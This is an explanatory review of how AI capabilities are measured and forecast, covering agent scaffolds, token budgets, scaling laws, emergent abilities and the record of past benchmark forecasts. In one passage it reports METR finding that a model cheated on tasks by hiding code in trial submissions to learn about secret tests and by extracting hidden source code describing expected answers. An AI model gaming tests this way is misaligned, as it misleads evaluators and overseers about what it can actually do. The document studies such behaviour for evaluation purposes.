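Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, looked for scaffold effects in a public leaderboard that reports the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent tests. Most models ran with both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the test. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. After accounting for price and for differences between the tests, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. But the effects differed by model, and on GAIA the same change of scaffold helped some models and harmed others.

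These results depend on the baseline, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. The general-purpose scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search, and a better baseline would leave less room for improvement. Many of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one test, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the test, and some scaffolds may work badly on other tests.

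Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The comparison partly reflects selection, because any six models from the top of a leaderboard will have similar scores. Adding a much weaker model would make the differences between models larger than the difference between scaffolds.

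### When better scaffolds hardly helped

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found a much smaller effect in 2024, when it ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, system administration and research. METR improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Together these changes raised the success rate by only 8 points, which could have been due to chance. OpenAI's post-training had already raised it from 5% to 30% (26 points before rounding), about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. Two existing scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

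These models are now old, but METR reached a similar result in February 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR's simple scaffolds made these horizons too short. METR therefore compared its ReAct scaffold with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.5, and its Triframe scaffold with OpenAI's Codex (the coding scaffold, not the older model of the same name), using GPT-5. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before each step.

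To test whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results at random and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about as often as chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR acknowledges that its versions of the two commercial scaffolds were still imperfect, and that a model trained for Codex might have done better with it.

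### Why the results differ

METR's 2026 test compared scaffolds that all gave the model what it needed for the tasks. Where scores differed widely between scaffolds, one scaffold often lacked something important. Astra lost its reasoning between moves, and the models tested on GAIA had no web search when run with ReAct. Removing an essential feature can lower a score far more than refining an adequate scaffold can raise it. Testers therefore need to vary the scaffold as well as the prompt before they conclude that a model lacks an ability.

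The effect of losing earlier reasoning also depends on the task. An agent that writes software can save its work in files, reread it and run tests, so it depends less on what remains in the context. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 provides no such tools, so the loss does more harm there.

A scaffold can also suit a model's training well or badly. OpenAI trains its models to use reasoning retained from earlier steps, so the Standard harness put them in unfamiliar conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned Claude Code and Codex for their own models, but mostly for work in which a person checks in. On METR's tasks, which involve no such person, GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help.

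A token limit can make an agent appear less able because its scaffold uses more tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models with three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight limit, the scaffold that used the most tokens would have run out and appeared much less able. Token limits don't explain METR's result for Claude Code, because METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens and the time horizon barely changed.

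Some reported effects of scaffolds may be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's success rate on 15 customer-service tasks from 66.7% to 40.0%, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same settings, its score rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two tasks.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

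A gain of 10 points on one test is hard to compare with a gain of 10 points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computation C, and a tool or scaffold then raises its score to p. Let C′ be the computation they would need to train a model that reaches p without the aid. Then

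compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If a model with a tool performs as well as a model without it that took five times as much computation to train, the gain from the tool is 5. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much computation as its original training. LATS, an agent scaffold, produced a gain of more than 10 on a set of programming problems, but running it took about 80 times as much computation as asking the model directly.

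The unit shows how much a test without suitable aids can understate a model's ability. On some tasks, the model may score like one trained with a tenth of the computation. But the gain applies only to the test that produced it, whereas more training usually helps with many tasks. InstructGPT's post-training produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and none on many other language tests. Testers also can't multiply the gains from two aids, since both may fix the same weakness. And if no model without aids has reached the aided score, testers can only put a lower limit on the gain. Davidson and colleagues calculated their figures from other researchers' published results and have little confidence in any single figure.

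### How many tokens are enough?

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much agents gain from larger budgets of inference-time compute. They used one simple scaffold with compaction and let models submit an answer, keep working and submit again. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget that testers typically use:

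| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

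The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their budgets less than doubled, while the budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. But on HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. More tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

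The evidence for the large gains also has weaknesses. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. A run also counted as a success if any of up to 999 submissions was correct, so part of the gain resembles the gain from repeated sampling. In half of the runs, the models learned whether each submission was correct, feedback that a user without an answer key could not give. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

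Budgets have an especially large effect on time horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

A fixed budget cuts off long tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to

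(time a skilled person needs)ᵇ, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

By this formula, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. One simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test with a limit of 10 million tokens would have shown every model failing, including those that could finish with more.

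Newer models also benefit more from large token budgets. Over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so a low limit can hide part of the progress between generations. Testers can check for this by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound, but if it has flattened, the remaining failures are less likely to be due to a shortage of tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve flattened early, and McFadyen and colleagues think the model had probably reached the limit of its ability. They add that flat curves may still rise with another scaffold or a different way of using the tokens.

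### When the scoring rule moves the limit

METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds too. Starace notes METR's warning, in its main paper on the method, that better elicitation can make a very large difference. For that paper, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested, and less effort on the rest. But a time horizon is a lower bound on ability only if the successes used to calculate it are genuine.

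In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored such runs:

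| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of scoring cheating has a drawback. Counting it as success credits the model for an ability the task was not meant to test. Counting it as failure can understate ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Long tasks were already scarce, as only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to the news site The Decoder.

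METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks would be a more direct check, because the model would have to solve them properly or fail.

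## Predicting unseen abilities from scaling curves

METR could use the long-term trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol because earlier models had completed some of the tasks. A forecaster has much less evidence when every model so far has failed. Forecasters usually test a series of increasingly large models, plot the results and extend the curve. This works well for a model's average error in predicting text, but much less well for particular abilities.

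### A formula for the error

A model's loss measures its error in predicting text. For each token in a large body of text, developers calculate minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it from the preceding tokens. The loss is the average of these numbers. A model with a loss of 2.7 gives the right token a probability of about 7%, as a geometric average, and one with a loss of 2.05 gives it about 13%.

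*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the scaling law for loss in this form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below with any amount of compute, because text is never fully predictable. Developers estimate L∞, A and α from small pilot runs. Suppose the floor is 1.7, α is 0.15 and a pilot run reaches a loss of 2.7. Each tenfold increase in compute then shrinks the part of the loss above the floor to 71% of its previous value, so the loss falls to 2.41, then 2.20, then 2.05.

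The forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the pilot runs. If α is really 0.13, the part above the floor will be 5% larger than forecast after a tenfold increase in compute and 15% larger after a thousandfold increase. Even so, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports only tiny deviations from these scaling laws over several orders of magnitude.

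The same paper explains why a predictable loss doesn't make abilities predictable. The loss averages over all kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and a larger model raises the probability of those tokens from 1% to 99%. The model now nearly always succeeds at addition instead of nearly always failing, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.00005. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where daily temperatures vary much more than seasonal averages.

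### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Ganguli and colleagues give three-digit addition in GPT-3 as an example of an ability that improves sharply with model size. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved less than 1% of the problems, the 13-billion version solved 8%, and the 175-billion version solved 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, little better than guessing, while the 280-billion version scored 60%. Scaling curves also cover only the abilities that someone has thought to test, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that developers may not know most of what a large model can do.

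Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected many such cases under the name of emergent abilities and listed the smallest model known to show each one:

| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, from a prompt | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition, from a prompt | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million |
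| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion |

The table shows that an ability does not appear at a fixed model size. After fine-tuning, a model with 40 million parameters could benefit from written steps on eight-digit addition, while GPT-3 needed thousands of times as many parameters to add shorter numbers from a prompt alone. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used about as much training compute. Wei and colleagues expected better data and training to lower these thresholds.

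Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how a flat curve can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one solved example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its training objective or its architecture, which reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model that reads in both. But PaLM, which also reads in one direction, later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters, so a larger model of the same type was enough.

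### Ten tokens that must all be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

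| Accuracy per token | Tokens right on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 of 10 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 of 10 | 90% |

The same arithmetic makes scores on the Tower of Hanoi fall sharply as the puzzle grows, but here the answer's length stays fixed while the model improves. According to Quanta Magazine, the three researchers found the pattern in real addition problems. When they scored how close the digits were to the correct answer, instead of requiring a perfect match, scores rose gradually with model size.

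The scaling law can account for jumps in test scores. If a model's average loss per token on the correct answer is ℓ, its probability of getting all of a ten-token answer right is e^(−10ℓ). Suppose ℓ halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The share of correct answers then rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14% and 37%. On a test with 100 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and a forecaster would see no sign of progress. A larger test or a measure based on token probabilities would show it.

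Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the "mirage" exists only because of the choice of metric. That goes too far if it means that nothing important changes suddenly. A bank transfer with nine of the ten account digits correct goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For tasks like these, the all-or-nothing score measures what users need, and it does rise steeply. Schaeffer's argument shows that a forecaster could have seen progress earlier with another measure.

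It is also easier to detect progress in small models than to predict how large a model must be to succeed. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks whose scores jumped, the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from this at what size the scores would rise. Long answers also cannot explain the jumps on multiple-choice tasks.

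Some jumps also remain when the measure changes, so the argument about scoring explains many jumps but not all. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and writing out words from phonetic symbols among the tasks where scores jumped even with partial credit. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites the mirage paper's own figure that 8% of the BIG-Bench tasks with very abrupt improvements remain emergent.

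Researchers also dispute what "emergence" means. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence in science requires a new and simpler description of a system, such as describing a fluid by its pressure instead of tracking every molecule, but not a sudden change. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) responds to the wider debate that networks do have emergent properties, and that people who argue about metrics miss this. Neither position helps a forecaster judge whether measurements on small models would have given warning of an ability.

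### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

On a multiple-choice test, the answer can be a single letter, so the arithmetic of long answers doesn't apply. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for another reason scores are hard to predict by testing five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and tracing each step of the score calculation.

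A tester starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct option among everything it could write. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1:

rescaled probability = probability of correct option / total probability of all listed options

Finally, the model gets a point if the correct option has the highest probability. For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely the result of each step followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of the first probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, this was true for only about 40%, and the final step weakened the correlation further.

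Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong one 1%, with most of the rest on words that aren't among the options. It gets the question right. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though its probability for the correct option is twice as high. Even if the probabilities of four options are rescaled to add up to 100%, a probability of 40% for the correct one doesn't determine whether the model is right. If the other 60% is spread evenly, each wrong option has 20% and the model is right, but if it all falls on one wrong option, the model is wrong.

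These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because each point depends on which option has the highest probability in that question. The Brier score, which gives credit according to the probabilities, didn't solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong options. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option in every question. This might be possible, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But for the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

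These results also limit how much finer measures can help. The probability of the correct answer often rises steadily long before the score does, but a forecaster still needs a way to predict the score from that probability.

### Extrapolating in two stages

One way to make the connection is to predict the loss from compute and then predict the score from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, describe a form that Gadre and colleagues used for the second stage:

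y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here y is the score on the task, x is the loss on text the model didn't train on, and the forecaster fits a, b and c to results from small models. Suppose c is −1, and models with losses of 3.0 and 2.5 score 35% and 43%. Each further 0.5 drop in loss then adds about 1.65 times as many points as the one before, so the forecast for a loss of 2.0 is about 56%.

Loss is a useful intermediate step because models that reach the same loss tend to get similar scores, even if one has more parameters and the other has seen more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues which found that this holds across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the training data stay the same. It adds that this can be true even of abilities that nobody can predict, so a forecaster may know that two future models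 will have the same abilities without knowing what those abilities will be.

Two-stage forecasts also need some models that already do better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Du and colleagues, who claim that abilities become predictable only once a model's loss falls below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the small models all score at chance, so the forecaster has only a flat line to extend. Averages over many tasks are easier to predict. Gadre and colleagues found that combined results from dozens of tests followed clearer trends than results from individual tests.

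Some researchers predict scores directly from compute, without using the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites Krajewski and colleagues (2025), who found that scores often follow simple power laws in compute when the experimenters control the training conditions. This result is encouraging, but outside forecasters rarely have models trained under such matched conditions.

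### Using models that other people have trained

Training a series of models only to make a forecast is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues (2024) used existing models from different families to derive what they called observational scaling laws. Families differ in data and training methods, so the same amount of compute doesn't produce the same ability in each. The method accounts for this by using many test scores to infer a few underlying variables that summarise what each model can do.

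Suppose models that do well at reading comprehension also tend to do well at general knowledge and simple coding. A forecaster could combine these scores into one number per model, then estimate how that number grows with compute within each model family. The forecaster could then pool models from all the families to estimate how the number relates to success on a harder task. Pooling gives far more data points for this second estimate than any one developer's models could.

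A forecaster who uses public models doesn't control how they were trained. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) that training on the tested tasks can make scores look more predictable, while also mixing in effects of when each model was made. If newer models were trained on more questions like those in the test, a forecaster may mistake the resulting gain for an effect of extra compute.

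### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

If small models all fail a task, a forecaster can fine-tune them on it. According to Zhao and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on an emergent task can make the ability appear in smaller models. This suggests that some small models had the capacity for the task, but their training text contained too few examples of it. The eight-digit addition result in the table above is an older example of the same effect.

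Fine-tuning can produce a rising scaling curve on a task where prompting produces a flat one. Suppose prompted models stay at chance up to 10 billion parameters, while fine-tuned models start to improve at 1 billion. A forecaster can then reduce the number of fine-tuning examples in steps and record how much larger models must be before they start to improve. Extrapolating that trend to the few examples that fit in a prompt gives an estimate of the model size at which prompting will start to work.

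The estimate can't extend far beyond the models tested, because fine-tuning shifts the threshold by only a limited amount. If even the largest available model fails after thorough fine-tuning, the forecaster again has only a flat line. The extrapolation also assumes that fine-tuning and pretraining lead to the same ability. If fine-tuning instead teaches a narrow trick for the test, as it might, its threshold would be of little use in predicting when the broader ability will appear.

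### How often the curves are regular

Lourie, Hu and Cho tested how often the simple relationship between loss and score holds by sorting the curves for the 46 tasks Gadre and colleagues had studied according to shape. On only 18 tasks, or 39%, did performance improve smoothly enough to follow the relationship closely. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed low and then jumped.

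The choice of text for measuring loss could even reverse a comparison between models. On CoQA, a test with questions about short passages, models trained on the web collection RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed, even though the models and their answers were the same.

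Curves also differed between research groups. Lourie and colleagues compared two groups' results on ten shared tasks and described three clear disagreements. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one group's results but followed a smooth curve in the other's. The groups had used different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in the other group's wider range of models.

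The 39% figure is the share of tasks in one collection that fit one kind of curve, not the probability that a forecast will succeed. A curve that fits past results can still fail beyond them. A wider range of models or better scoring might also make some of the irregular curves regular. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that they used data from only two projects and that better methods could overcome the problem. But they show that a forecaster can't assume a smooth curve for a new task.

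Even the scaling law for loss can seem to disappear if researchers search too little. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The result depended on how many combinations of hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each training step, they tried at each scale:

| Combinations tried | Resulting scaling law |
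|---|---|
| 4 | None visible |
| 16 | Not yet reliable |
| 64 | Visible but imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models were more sensitive to these settings. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A researcher who tried only four combinations could have wrongly reported that small models don't follow a scaling law, just as a tester who tries too few prompts can wrongly report that a model lacks an ability.

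Other researchers are looking for more flexible formulas. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tests a new formula against three older ones on predicting language performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to avoid fixed formulas, but describes reliable prediction of task performance as an unsolved problem. A more flexible formula can fit more curve shapes, but if performance is flat until it jumps, results from before the jump may not contain the information any formula would need to predict it.

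### The same model with a different random seed

Most scaling curves show one training run at each size. But the outcome of a run can be very sensitive to its seed, the number that determines the random starting parameters and usually the order of the data. Havlík cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen (2021) that changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as replacing all of them with new random values.

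Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that largely failed. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose more gradually. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

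Training only one model at each size can make a gradual change like this look like a threshold. Suppose the probability that a training run produces an ability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 34% chance of seeing two failures followed by two successes, which would make the ability seem to require at least the third size. There is also a 25% chance that some model will fail where a smaller one succeeded, which could look like the ability getting worse with scale.

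Size still mattered, since none of the one-layer models learned to add the longer numbers, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A developer who trained only one model per size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed to learn the task.

The same pattern appeared in a more realistic test. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced part of the final layers with random values, and trained them further on a mixture of MMLU questions and news. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's results over 80 seeds fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because the model didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The larger model consistently scored around or above chance.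 This is weaker evidence about how knowledge or reasoning develops, because much of the split concerns the answer format rather than knowledge, and the models had already been through full training once.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in the Pythia models. They examined ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that it had already seen once. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size did. Larger models also learned it earlier in training on average, but the timing varied between runs.

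The probability that a model assigned to the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply within a short stretch of training. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain this jump. The jump coincided with changes in which earlier tokens the attention heads drew on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before the jump, and this recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could therefore do nearly everything the task required except draw on the right tokens.

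They confirmed this explanation on artificial tasks whose correct attention pattern they knew. In one, the model had to apply simple rules to rows of cells. With rows of 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but when the researchers pushed its attention towards the correct cells, it learned almost immediately. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model could not learn the rules.

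If a model acquires many small skills at different moments, its average loss can still fall smoothly, because each skill affects only a small part of the text. This idea, which Baherwani and colleagues take from Michaud and colleagues, would explain how loss can be predictable when abilities are not. The evidence comes from models below a billion parameters and from elementary tasks, and nobody can afford to train a leading model hundreds of times to check whether its abilities also vary from run to run. If they do, one large model could fail a task that another of the same size and design passes, and forecasters should predict a probability of success instead of a single threshold.

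### Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

Older scaling curves relate a model's abilities to its size, data or training compute, or to its loss after next-token training. Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute come after that stage, so neither invalidates the scaling law for loss. But with them, models with the same loss can get different scores on the same test.

In experiments by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning nearly tripled Qwen2.5-7B's score with one attempt per problem. A formula that uses only the original model's loss would predict the same score before and after this training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites 2025 studies that found large differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute, because post-training often brings out latent abilities.

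Reinforcement learning could also produce new jumps. In the example based on Li and Liu's formula, training multiplied the odds of success by about 22,000. If larger original models succeed more often, but still too rarely for an ordinary test to detect, the same training would have these results:

| Success rate before reinforcement learning | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
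| 1 in 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% |

All four original models would probably score zero on a 100-question test with one attempt per question, but after training their scores would range from almost zero to almost perfect. Such rare successes may not come up in real training, so the actual scores could be lower. The calculation still gives forecasters a reason to measure very small success rates in the original models, using token probabilities or many thousands of samples, before they treat scores of zero as evidence about what further training will achieve.

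Forecasts that ignore inference-time compute can also be far too low, since a larger token budget made the hacking tasks that AISI estimated models could complete about seven times as long. A forecaster comparing models of different sizes therefore has to hold post-training and the token budget constant, or include both in the formula. Trends over calendar time, such as METR's time horizons, avoid this by combining the effects of everything developers changed between releases. But a forecaster who extends such a trend assumes that these changes together will keep producing gains at the same rate, even if developers run short of one kind of improvement or discover another.

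## How past claims of inability fared, and how to forecast from them

Since 2021, forecasters have published many predictions about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. People often underestimated later models, sometimes badly. But some doubts have been right so far, and some abilities came later than experts promised.

### Forecasts that were far too low

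In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that the best score on that date was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

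Timing made the error on MATH look larger, because the record result came out on the day of the deadline. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 using software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that models would by 2026 beat the score they reached in June 2022.

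The forecasters also had little evidence. A commenter on Steinhardt's post recalled that the only results on MATH in 2021 came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 prompted with solved examples but no chain of thought. The scores were low partly because of how researchers had tested the models. The commenter argued that after so few attempts, forecasters should have spread their probabilities much more widely and given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance.

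In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong on all four questions, so these aren't four independent mistakes.

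The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel made a similar error. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

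That result is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. But the question was about the best recorded score, so a lucky run counts, and forecasters should have allowed for one.

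FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how fast a very low score can rise. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, according to the technology site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the set. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to errors in the problems. But even if a similar share of the Tier 4 problems had faulty answers, and the best 2025 model had solved every one of those, its score would have been under 50%, so most of the rise must be real.

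### Forecasts that came close

Forecasters did better once models had begun to succeed. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of how models would score on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The forecasting website Metaculus did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

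Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better use of chain of thought, and estimated how many points each might add. Most of them contributed, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. His review stresses the value of leaving room for improvements that aren't on the list.

A survey by the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers with the results:

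| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, human experts score 1. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 raised the scores on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and on FrontierMath to 24%, so some participants knew of much higher starting points than the table shows.

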